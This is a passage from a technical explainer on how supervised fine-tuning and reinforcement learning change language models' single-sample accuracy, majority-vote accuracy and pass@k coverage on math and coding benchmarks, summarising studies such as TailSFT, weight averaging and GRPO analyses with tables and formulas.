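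The same dip appears within single training runs. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell during the first few passes over the data, rose above the original level, then slipped a little. They attribute the early fall to a sudden change of style, made worse by exposure bias. During SFT, the model predicts each token after a correct partial solution by R1. In a test, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, which SFT didn't train it to do.

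Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found dips in scores across several model families, mostly on subjects outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long math solutions. After one pass over the data, its math scores had risen substantially, but its scores for instruction following and open-ended chat were below the original model's. After eight passes, both were above the original's. Math scores dipped only briefly, and only in some runs. Responses were usually longest when accuracy was lowest. At that stage the models kept exploring unproductive approaches, while later their correct responses contained more checking and less aimless exploration.

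A model in the middle of such a dip has partly lost its old style and hasn't fully learned the new one. Its mistakes should be scattered, so voting and coverage should fall less than pass@1. If its responses run until they reach the length limit, the results should resemble Model D's, where raising the limit restores the score. These are predictions from the mechanism, because the experiments on dips measured only single-sample accuracy. A developer can check more directly by comparing several checkpoints. If accuracy is rising and responses are getting shorter, more training may reverse the drop without voting or RL.

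### Learning rate and poor examples

Longer training doesn't help if the learning rate stays too high. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Ren and colleagues instead doubled the rate, kept it constant and made sixteen passes over the data. Scores recovered from the early dip on several benchmarks, then fell on most of them, including mathematics, while responses grew longer again. Sixteen passes at the usual rate, with a gradual reduction, did not cause this decline.

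A lower learning rate can protect abilities that the training data doesn't cover. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models for specialized tasks and found that smaller learning rates avoided much of the damage to general skills while producing similar gains on those tasks. In some cases, damage remained, and none of the other remedies they tried removed it completely.

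The quality of the examples matters as well. Ren and colleagues also trained three base models on NuminaMath, a collection whose solutions they consider low in quality. The models lost accuracy on MATH-500 and even more on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | MATH-500 before SFT | MATH-500 after | LiveCodeBench before SFT | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 77.8% | 74.8% | 37.5% | 20.4% |
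| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.8% | 72.5% | 29.1% | 7.9% |
| InternLM2.5-20B-Base | 53.7% | 45.7% | 17.6% | 3.9% |

All three models improved on both benchmarks when trained on short, step-by-step summaries of correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, so SFT doesn't inevitably cause the drop, even when the training solutions are short. The very low programming scores could mean that the models became worse at programming, or that they stopped presenting their code in a form the test could run.

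Neither cause is enough to predict whether voting will help. A high learning rate amplifies whatever the examples teach. If the examples teach a varied and unfamiliar style, the model's errors may be scattered and a vote may help. But if many of the examples skip the same necessary step, the model will tend to skip it too, and the resulting wrong answer can become the most frequent one.

### Seeing the same solutions again and again

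Developers with few examples often train on them several times, which can look like a good choice immediately after training. With the number of updates held fixed, Ren and colleagues got 61.7% on the 2024 AIME from eight passes over 2,500 examples and 48.0% from one pass over 20,000.

The harm may appear only when someone trains the model again. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on correct solutions that the same model had written, so the training added almost nothing new. One copy was trained on 579 solutions, about eight times each. Another was trained on 4,480 different solutions, once each. A third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, equally often, but with a new solution nearly every time. All three then solved about 95% of 221 MATH-500 problems.

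Sheikh next gave each copy a round of SFT on everyday instructions. After one pass at the same learning rate as before, the copy trained on repeated solutions had fallen from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other two hadn't changed. In a harsher test, with only 20 updates at three times the learning rate, it fell to 59.3%, and the others were again unharmed. The third copy had trained on equally few problems, so the damage came from training repeatedly on the same texts.

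The learning rate made a large difference here too. Sixty updates at the lower rate and twenty at three times that rate give the same product of updates and rate, but the first left accuracy 13.1 points below that of the copy that saw each solution once, and the second left it 36.2 points below. The size of the drop also depended on which solutions were repeated, ranging from 12.6 to 61.1 points in the harsher test, though there was always a drop.

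After the second round of SFT, the model failed all four tries at some problems it had previously solved in at least three of four. Four failures don't show that it had lost the ability to solve a problem, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 53%. Five updates on a total of 160 correct solutions to new problems raised its accuracy from 59.3% back to 93.9%. Twenty updates on answers to mostly non-mathematical chat prompts did just as well, as long as the answers included reasoning before the reply. Sheikh concludes that the second round had suppressed the model's reasoning without erasing it.

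Extra samples might not have revealed this. After another harsh test, in which the second round rewarded bare answers to unrelated puzzles, the model solved only 22.5% of the problems. Its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the copy that saw each solution once, and 40% of its responses had no answer in the required box. A vote can't recover much from responses that stop before reaching an answer. Yet this version also returned to 92.8% after five updates. A model that needs only a little retraining can therefore have low coverage and fail a vote.

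Two methods prevented the damage. One was to use a new solution each time a problem was repeated. The other was to mix the original solutions into the second round of SFT, as 6.25% of each batch. Sheikh tested this second method only at the lower learning rate. All these experiments used LoRA, so the damage might be harder to undo after training that changes all the weights.

### When the model stops reasoning before it answers

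All the scores from Sheikh's experiments so far come from tests in which the software opened the model's reasoning block, forcing it to reason before answering. When the software didn't do this, SFT on everyday instructions had a much broader effect. In the harsher test, neither the copies nor the original model still reasoned before answering after this training, and they solved between 22% and 34% of the problems. Before the training, the original model had solved 74.7% without the software opening the block. When the software did open it, the original model solved 95.6% after the training, about as many as before.

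A developer who measured only free responses would have seen a very large drop in pass@1 and might have concluded that the original model had lost most of its mathematical ability. Voting would have been a poor test, because the model's most frequent answer without reasoning can be wrong even on problems it would solve with reasoning. Making the model reason first takes less compute and gives a clearer result.

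### Accuracy and the probability of a given solution

A model can solve fewer problems after SFT without assigning less probability to good solutions. Sheikh measured the probability that each copy assigned to solutions written by the original model. After training on repeated solutions, the probability per token was about 10% lower than under the original model, yet accuracy was still 95.4%. After the harsher round of SFT on instructions, accuracy had fallen to 59.3%, but the original model's solutions had become slightly more probable, regaining about a twentieth of the log probability they had lost.

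The solutions that the damaged copy had written before the second round became less probable, and after 20 updates it assigned them a lower probability than the original model did. The relationship between probability and accuracy therefore depends on which model wrote the solutions. For the original model's solutions, the two moved in opposite directions.

Supervised fine-tuning can lower single-sample accuracy even when it makes reference solutions more probable. The probability of a reference solution is computed by predicting each token from the correct text before it, whereas a sampled response builds on the model's own text, where an early mistake or stopping too soon can make the final answer wrong. A developer therefore can't use the probability of reference solutions, or the training loss based on it, in place of sampling.

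### Forgetting

SFT can also permanently remove abilities. If it does, coverage should fall even with very many samples, majority-vote accuracy should fall too, and a little training on unrelated material shouldn't restore either. Researchers often use "forgetting" more loosely, for any loss of accuracy on something the model used to do.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked a Llama and a Qwen model as they learned a card game in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second version used for testing. The Llama model did best on the second version at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, then got worse at it while still improving at the first. Its loss on the first version also kept falling, so the usual signs of overfitting did not appear.

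It isn't clear how much arithmetic the model had forgotten. If it had merely got used to counting a king as 10, it would make the same mistake in most samples, so neither a vote nor a moderate number of extra tries would help. Jin and colleagues found that RL could restore much of the lost accuracy from some checkpoints, which also suggests the ability was still there.

SFT can also narrow what a model does. With the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7 and a target of 24, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 and 4 + 10 × (7 − 5) are both correct. If the training example contains the first, SFT makes the second less probable. Over many examples, this could reduce the number of methods a model uses and leave it with fewer alternatives when its usual method fails.

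How much a model forgets seems to depend on how far training moves it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that two models give to the same text. Fine-tuned models that diverged more from the original model on the new task had forgotten more of their earlier skills. SFT can move a model arbitrarily far from the original because it fits the model to whatever examples it is given, while RL on the model's own samples tends to reach solutions close to the original model.

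Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. Sheikh trained another copy on solutions with almost no repetition, which the original model had written at a lower temperature. By a similar measure, this copy moved about three quarters as far from the original as the copy trained on repeated solutions, but later SFT didn't harm it. Shenfeld and colleagues studied how well old skills survive new training, while Sheikh studied how well newly trained reasoning survives the next round. Still, a developer shouldn't treat a large divergence as proof of damage.

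### What happens to the vote

None of these experiments on reasoning style, long solutions, early dips or repetition compared majority-vote accuracy before and after the drop. The claim that majority voting would restore the score in these cases therefore rests on the arithmetic of voting and, for off-model SFT, on the partly closed gap in coverage. Kontonis and colleagues took a majority vote after SFT but compared it with single attempts by the original model.

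Hu and colleagues measured majority-vote accuracy over eight samples (maj@8) on math benchmarks before and after ordinary SFT. The average for Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 52.81% to 42.16%. A drop this large makes it likely that pass@1 fell too, though it doesn't prove it.

A vote over eight samples would have restored Model A's accuracy, since it gives the right answer about 99% of the time on each problem the model can still solve. So SFT must have damaged Qwen3-8B-Base more than this on at least some problems. A wrong answer may have become the most frequent one, or the correct answer may have become too rare for eight samples. At a success rate of 0.2, even if the wrong answers are all different, a vote over eight samples is right only 54% of the time, although a vote over enough samples would find the correct answer. Repeating the comparison with 64 or more samples per problem would show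 how much of the loss came from correct answers being too rare for eight samples.

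## Supervised fine-tuning that raises pass@1 while coverage shrinks or grows

SFT often raises pass@1, but a rise is as poor a guide to coverage as a fall. In some runs, the model solves fewer problems when given many tries than it did earlier in training, and in others it solves far more. A developer who sees pass@1 go up has little reason to draw the extra samples that would show this change.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tracked coverage throughout SFT. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 reworded problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. At each checkpoint they drew 100 responses per test problem, estimated the success rate on each problem and calculated pass@k from it. Pass@1 kept rising throughout training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.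 The last checkpoint was therefore the best by pass@1, but a developer who could check 32 responses per problem would do better with a much earlier one.

They also measured how varied Gemma's 100 responses to each GSM8K problem were, using the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how similar the responses were in meaning. The two correct routes to $18 on the egg problem count as different sequences. Variety fell on all three measures as SFT went on, until the model gave most of its probability to a single line of reasoning. A model that becomes more accurate will give fewer distinct answers anyway, so the fall in coverage is better evidence that this narrowing did harm.

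### Success rates that move apart

A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@2 of 0.75. If further training makes it always solve the first and never the second, pass@1 stays at 0.5, as in the comparison by Dragoi and colleagues, but pass@2 drops to 0.5. Pass@2 on the first problem rises by only 0.25, because it was already 0.75, while pass@2 on the second falls by 0.75. If the model still solved the second problem 10% of the time, pass@1 would rise to 0.55 and pass@4 would fall from 0.94 to 0.67.

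Dang and colleagues express this as a formula. Let b be the average error rate, which is 1 minus pass@1, and let V be the variance of the success rates between problems. Then

pass@k ≤ 1 − (b² + V)^(k/2).

For k = 2 the two sides are equal, because the average of (1 − p)² is the square of the average error plus the variance. In the example, b stays at 0.5 while V rises from 0 to 0.25, so pass@2 falls from 0.75 to 0.5. For larger k, Jensen's inequality gives an upper limit instead of an equality. Pass@1 depends only on b, so it doesn't change when V alone increases.

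On GSM8K, longer SFT lowered Gemma's average error but also moved its success rates on individual problems toward 0 and 1, as one would expect if the model settles on one answer to each problem. Nearly every sample then gives that answer, so when it is wrong, neither majority voting nor a few extra tries will help.

When k is above 2, the variance of the success rates doesn't determine coverage by itself. For example, model A might solve half the problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, while model B solves nine tenths of the problems 56% of the time and the rest never. Both have a pass@1 of about 0.5, but model A's success rates vary more. Model A has lower coverage than model B with two tries (0.66 versus 0.73) but higher coverage with 16 (0.99 versus 0.90). At large k, coverage depends mostly on how many problems have a success rate close to zero, so a developer should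 look at the lowest success rates as well as the spread.

### Averaging early and late weights

Early checkpoints had better coverage and late ones had better pass@1, so Dang and colleagues combined them by setting every weight halfway between its value after one pass over the data and its value at a later checkpoint. The method, WiSE-FT, comes from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which mixes a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Mixing weights needs no further training, so trying other proportions takes little compute. On the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet and five variants of it, the best proportion beat an even mix by at most 0.4 points on average.

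With weight averaging, pass@1 and pass@k both rose throughout SFT on GSM8K. On MATH-500, Dang and colleagues also chose one response from many, either by majority vote or with a reward model (a separate network that scores responses). The averaged Gemma model scored 5 to 7 points higher than the last SFT checkpoint, and the gap grew with the number of samples. Starting RL from averaged weights also led to a higher pass@1 with less data than starting from the last checkpoint or an early one. It isn't clear why averaging keeps the strengths of both checkpoints, and Dang and colleagues tested it on models of at most 7 billion parameters.

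Raising the temperature didn't have the same effect. At 1.5, the last checkpoint's success rates were less extreme, but its average accuracy fell. No tested temperature, up to 1.6, raised any ordinary SFT checkpoint's coverage to that of the final averaged model.

Dang and colleagues also estimated the coverage of an ideal sampler that tries the model's most probable answers in order, without repeating any. In one GSM8K test, the correct answer was among the two most probable on 76% of the problems, but two ordinary samples included it only 57% of the time. With four answers, the figures were 83% and 67%. Much of the missing coverage with few samples therefore comes from drawing the same wrong answer again. On many of these problems, the correct answer is the model's second or third most probable answer, so the model hasn't lost it.

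### Large gains on hard problems

Coverage held up better when Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, the model again gave fewer distinct answers as training went on, but its coverage didn't fall. Pass@16 and pass@32 rose more slowly after the first few passes over the data, while pass@1 kept rising at the same rate.

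In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found large increases in coverage with similar data. They trained the pretrained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for three passes over 45,000 and 90,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. They tested the models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME and 40 from the easier 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each model made 48 attempts at the original wording of a problem, 48 at paraphrases, 48 at versions with different numbers and 80 at translations into five languages. The last column shows the share of problems that a model answered correctly at least once in these 224 attempts.

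| Model and problems | pass@1 | 48 tries, original wording | 224 tries, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 2.5% → 22.7% | 27% → 62% | 47% → 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 2.9% → 28.6% | 27% → 72% | 55% → 83% |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 22.4% → 62.8% | 82% → 98% | 100% → 98% |
| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 27.7% → 73.2% | 85% → 98% | 98% → 100% |

The 224-try figure differs from ordinary pass@224 because a problem counts as solved even if the model solves only an easier variant. The 48 tries at the original wording are a cleaner test, and the gain on AIME is even larger there. The 4B model solves about 21 more of the 60 problems, far too many to be chance.

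Lucky guesses can't explain the gain either. Across all 100 problems, the 4B model averaged 26 different answers in 48 responses before SFT and 8 afterwards, so guessing would have helped the original model more. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to write a complete solution with a clearly marked answer, which pretrained models often fail to do. But the gain also held across different wordings, as the share of problems that the 4B model could solve in all three paraphrases, with 16 tries at each, rose from 26% to 58%.

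On AMC, both models already solved nearly every problem within 224 tries, so SFT could do little except make correct answers more frequent. The 4B model's drop from 100% to 98% reflects a single problem. Li and colleagues warn that the models may have seen these older problems in pretraining.

Like Gemma, both Qwen3 models gave fewer distinct answers after SFT, but their coverage rose. Giving fewer distinct answers reduces coverage only if correct answers are among those lost.

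### Why coverage moved in opposite directions

These studies differ in their models, training data and test problems, so comparing them can't isolate why coverage grew in some and shrank in others. One likely reason is how much room there was to improve. If a model already solves a problem 30% of the time, at least one of 32 tries will almost always succeed, so SFT can hardly raise coverage on that problem. Large gains are possible only where the success rate is close to zero, as it was on many AIME problems.

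The source of the solutions probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger than the models Li and colleagues trained, so training on its solutions could teach those models approaches they would almost never have sampled.

Training length must have affected coverage in the runs by Dang and colleagues, because coverage rose and then fell while the data stayed the same. They trained their small models for ten passes over the data, whereas Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models for three. On all 100 problems in their original wording, Qwen3-4B's pass@48 rose from 49% before training to 70%, 75% and 76% after successive passes. Pass@1 had levelled off at about 39% by the second pass. More passes might eventually have lowered coverage.

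The effect of variety is easier to isolate in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, where Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own solutions to programming problems, so no stronger model was involved. For each problem, the model wrote five solutions in sequence, with its earlier attempts and a request for a different one in the prompt. They then removed the earlier attempts and trained the model to write each solution from the problem alone. They didn't check whether the solutions were correct. A control run used five solutions per problem that the model had written independently.

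| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@100 | Change in pass@100 in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% | +0.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% | +1.8 points |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% | −3.4 points |

Fine-tuning on varied solutions raised coverage by more than ten points on each benchmark, while fine-tuning on the same number of independent solutions made little difference or lowered it. The model trained on varied solutions outperformed the original when given at least two or three tries per problem. It also improved on problems left out of training, so it hadn't just memorized more solutions to the test problems.

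Raising the original model's temperature achieved part of this gain without training. On HumanEval+, a change from 0.8 to 2.6 brought pass@100 to 91.0%, which was more than half of the fine-tuned model's gain, and the remaining difference between the two models wasn't statistically clear. At 2.6, though, the original model's correct programs were less varied in structure than the fine-tuned model's.

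A developer who looked only at pass@1 would have rejected all three fine-tuned models. On DS-1000, the 6.4-point loss matters to anyone who gets only one answer.

### Training on the model's own correct answers

Many developers improve a model by repeatedly sampling its answers and training it on the correct ones. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that this can raise pass@1 while making the model worse in other ways, a pattern they call self-improvement reversal. They began with ordinary SFT on a benchmark's training set, then ran up to four more rounds on the model's own answers. Some runs used only SFT. Others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor correct answers over incorrect ones, or alternated between SFT and DPO.

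With SFT alone, Llama-2-7B gained 12.3 points on GSM8K after the initial round, reaching 53.9%. Wu and colleagues tested whether such gains were new abilities, using problems that later versions of Mistral-7B solved with greedy decoding but the first-round version didn't. Given up to 64 samples, the first-round version solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the later rounds had mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

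This evidence is weaker on some benchmarks, such as CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options and random guessing would almost certainly succeed within 64 tries. The selection of problems also favors the conclusion, because a model can miss a problem with greedy decoding and still solve it 40% of the time when sampling. Wu and colleagues drew these extra samples only from the first-round version, so we can't tell from this test whether later versions lost coverage.

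More worryingly, Wu and colleagues found that sampled solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and equations from round to round, among both correct and incorrect solutions. They also tested models trained on GSM8K on harder algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy fell over the rounds when training used SFT alone or alternated it with DPO. Accuracy rose with DPO alone, but mostly on the easier problems, so the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened.

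Training on a model's own solutions can't be the whole problem, since Fithian and colleagues did that too. They asked for varied solutions and kept all of them, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled independently and kept only correct answers. Keeping only correct answers means that a problem supplies more training examples the more often the model solves it, and none if the model never does.

### Fine-tuning that aims to keep coverage

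The usual SFT loss for a solution is −log q, where q is the probability that the model assigns to it. The loss keeps falling as q rises toward 1, so training keeps raising the probability of solutions that the model would already produce within a few tries. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT with this loss consistently reduces variety, and attributes this to the model losing pretrained knowledge and neglecting rare patterns in the training data.

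*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) proposes a loss that matches the way people will use the samples. For K tries, it replaces −log q with

−log(1 − (1 − q)^K).

With K = 16, a solution with a probability of 0.01 gets about 93% of the usual gradient. At a probability of 0.3, it gets about 2%, because 16 tries would almost certainly include that solution anyway.

In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) achieve something similar by leaving out examples. They first record the original model's loss per token on every training solution. At each training step, they compare the current loss with the recorded one, drop the solutions in the batch whose loss has fallen furthest and train on the rest. A solution whose loss has fallen from 1.2 to 0.4 is therefore dropped before one whose loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, although the model now fits both equally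 well. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a well-chosen relative cutoff gives coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or any fixed cutoff.

On the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, TailSFT gave higher pass@16 than ordinary SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of training set and benchmark. Pass@1 was higher in nine combinations and lower in the other nine. The largest gain was on CruxEval-O, where the model has to predict a program's output. TailSFT raised pass@16 there from 24.2% to 41.0% and pass@1 from 4.2% to 13.2%. Most of the other gains in pass@16 were below five points.

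Malladi and colleagues also offer a way to tell in advance when TailSFT is likely to help. They take the problems that the original model solves in some but not nearly all sets of 16 tries. For each problem, they calculate the expected change in pass@16 from the success rates before and after ordinary SFT, then divide the total losses by the total gains. Suppose SFT lowers the success rate on one problem from 0.10 to 0.02 and raises it on another from 0.15 to 0.80. Average pass@1 more than triples, from 0.125 to 0.41, but expected pass@16 falls by 0.54 on the first problem and rises by only 0.07 on the second, a ratio of about 7.

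A ratio above 1 means ordinary SFT lost more coverage on these problems than it gained, which happened in 11 of the 18 combinations. TailSFT improved coverage of these problems in ten of those 11 and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also helped in several cases with a ratio below 1, so a low ratio isn't a reason to rule out TailSFT.

Better coverage after SFT can be worth a lower pass@1 if RL comes next. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) added a term to the SFT loss that encourages variety at selected tokens, and two models then scored 2.06 and 1.20 points higher on average after RL. Malladi and colleagues compared TailSFT with ordinary SFT five times, and TailSFT led to a pass@1 that was 1.2 to 3.9 points higher after GRPO each time. In the three programming comparisons, its pass@1 had been lower before GRPO. After SFT on one of the code collections, the TailSFT model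 solved 51.4% of MBPP+ problems on a single try and the ordinary model solved 53.0%. After the same GRPO training, the TailSFT model solved 73.5% and the ordinary model 69.6%.

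## How reinforcement learning turns coverage into single-sample accuracy

TailSFT probably leads to better results after GRPO because RL learns from the correct responses the model samples. A model that solves many problems some of the time can therefore be a better starting point than one that solves fewer problems every time.

### One update of GRPO

GRPO weights each response by comparing its reward with the others in its group of G responses to the same prompt. If a share m of the group is correct, the weights are

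+√((1 − m)/m) for a correct response and −√(m/(1 − m)) for a wrong one.

In the egg problem, four of the ten responses are correct, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.22 and each incorrect one gets −0.82. When only one of eight responses is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training strongly reinforces a rare success.

Most versions limit how much training can change the model. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the token was sampled. Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model after SFT. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, set the penalty coefficient to 0.04, and drew new responses after every update.

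Only a mixed group, with both correct and wrong responses, has weights other than zero. If the success rate is p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Mixed group, G = 8 | Mixed group, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

With groups of eight samples, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time provides a training signal about once in 13 visits. Larger groups raise that frequency but take more compute, and no group size helps if the success rate is zero.

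### From updates to odds

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual goal of RL as the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, we can work out the best possible model exactly. It gives response y the probability

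π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* into the goal. For any model π, the goal then equals τ ln Z − τ KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so π* does best.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^(1/τ), before rescaling. The odds of a correct response therefore change by that factor:

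p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/τ) × p/(1 − p).

A τ of one third multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 20. On the egg problem, $18 starts with a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The odds become 40 to 3, a probability of 93%. The three wrong answers share the remaining 7% in the same proportions as before, so $26 gets 3.5%, $14 gets 2.3% and $24 gets 1.2%. A success rate of 1% would rise to 17% and one of 0.1% to 2%, but a rate of zero would stay at zero.

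Researchers call this kind of change sharpening. The model becomes more likely to give correct answers that it already gave some of the time, so pass@1 rises. Pass@k at large k stays about the same because the model would have produced those answers in that many tries anyway.

The ideal solution never lowers a success rate. It would even improve coverage on very hard problems, since raising a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 2% raises its chance of being solved in 256 tries from 23% to 99%. If coverage stays flat or falls in an experiment, success rates on the hardest problems haven't risen as the formula predicts. One likely reason is that, at a success rate of 0.1%, a group of eight responses contains both correct and incorrect ones less than 1% of the time. Another is that the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an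 update that helps on one problem can hurt on another.

### A failed vote doesn't rule out a gain

The odds formula depends on the probability of a correct response and makes no reference to the modal answer. This matters for the three models that each scored 42% on 100 problems after SFT. Model A solves 70 problems 60% of the time with scattered errors. Model B always solves 42 problems and never the rest. Model C solves 28 problems 90% of the time and another 42 problems 40% of the time, with a single wrong answer taking the other 60%. If RL multiplies the odds by 20 on every problem, the scores become:

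| | pass@1 after SFT | Large vote after SFT | pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 42% | 70% | 68% |
| Model B | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Model C | 42% | 28% | 67% |

C gains almost as much as A, even though a developer who chose models for further training by their majority-vote results would reject C first. RL with a checked reward needs correct samples, but the correct answer doesn't have to be the most frequent one.

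RL can also correct C's vote. A correct answer with probability p overtakes a wrong one with probability q if the factor times p is greater than q. With a factor of 20, a correct answer at 4% overtakes a wrong one at 60%. The table assumes that RL has the same effect on every test problem. In practice, developers train on other problems, so how well the improvement carries over to the test problems has to be measured.

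### What happened to votes and coverage

Shao and colleagues found that RL raised maj@k but not pass@k. They started from an SFT model, as a developer with a reduced pass@1 would, and trained it on about 144,000 questions from the model's SFT data. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose on Chinese math benchmarks that the RL questions didn't cover. They suspected that coverage didn't grow because they used only familiar questions and ordinary sampling, so a different setup might have increased it.

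Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested many more models on mathematics, programming and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The RL versions did better with a few tries, but the models they were trained from overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 tries.

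In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics, and tested it on those problems and 821 others:

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
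| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, pass@1 rose 14.9 points over the first 150 steps, while coverage fell 0.8 points. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only 3.2 points and coverage fell 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Pass@1 on the training problems rose another 16 points over those later steps, which means that much of what the model learned in them applied only to the training problems. Stopping after the first 150 steps would have kept most of the gain and nearly all the coverage.

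Five other RL algorithms gave similar results, with pass@1 on the new problems ranging from 23.8% to 28.1% and pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the five produced models with slightly higher coverage than the original model, so RL doesn't always narrow the set of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, another Qwen2.5-7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems before RL. Afterwards it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of about 50 programming problems, a different model lost four problems and gained one after RL, which could easily be chance.

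For AIME they drew up to 1,024 responses per problem, enough that a model could get some answers right by guessing. To limit this, they removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The original model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL version to four of six. Guessing doesn't explain most of these successes, though the numbers are small.

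Less varied sampling explains only part of the lower coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its token probabilities were as spread out as the original model's, its coverage improved a little but stayed below the original's.

Most of their math runs started from pretrained models, which often failed to present an answer properly. Some of the rise in pass@1 must come from learning the format, so a model that has already had SFT may have less to gain from RL. RL also left a lot of coverage unused. After 450 steps, the model solved 28.3% of the new problems on one try, while the original could solve 69.1% within 256 tries. Other training setups may go further, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its original capacity.

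### Gains by starting success rate

Kim and colleagues looked for the reason why accuracy rises and coverage doesn't. They compared two small Qwen2.5 models with their RL versions, using 256 responses to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems and the 500 problems of MATH-500:

| Model and problems | pass@1 | maj@256 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, training | 64.0% → 80.9% | 76.8% → 82.1% | 97.2% → 97.1% |
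| 1.5B, test | 60.6% → 74.2% | 72.0% → 80.8% | 97.2% → 97.0% |
| 3B, training | 59.3% → 67.9% | 80.9% → 82.2% | 92.7% → 92.1% |
| 3B, test | 54.9% → 63.6% | 76.5% → 79.5% | 95.8% → 95.8% |

The 3B comparison is cleaner because the 1.5B model and its RL version had different prompts. After RL, voting accuracy on the test problems rose by 3.0 points for the 3B model and 8.8 points for the 1.5B model, so the most frequent answer changed from wrong to correct on a net 15 and 44 problems, respectively. Even so, a vote over 256 responses from the original 3B model was right 76.5% of the time, far more often than a single response after RL.

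Kim and colleagues then grouped the problems by how many of the original model's 256 responses were correct. For the 1.5B model on the training problems, the average success rate rose by:

| Correct responses before RL | Gain |
|---|---|
| 65 to 128 | 36.6 points |
| 17 to 64 | 24.7 points |
| 1 to 4 | 0.6 points |
| 0 | 0.5 points |

Multiplying the odds of success in every group by the same factor can't produce this pattern. If we take the middle of each range as the starting point, the odds rose about fivefold in the first group, less than fourfold in the second, and only about 60% in the third. A fivefold rise in the third group's odds would have raised success rates of about 1% to nearly 5%.

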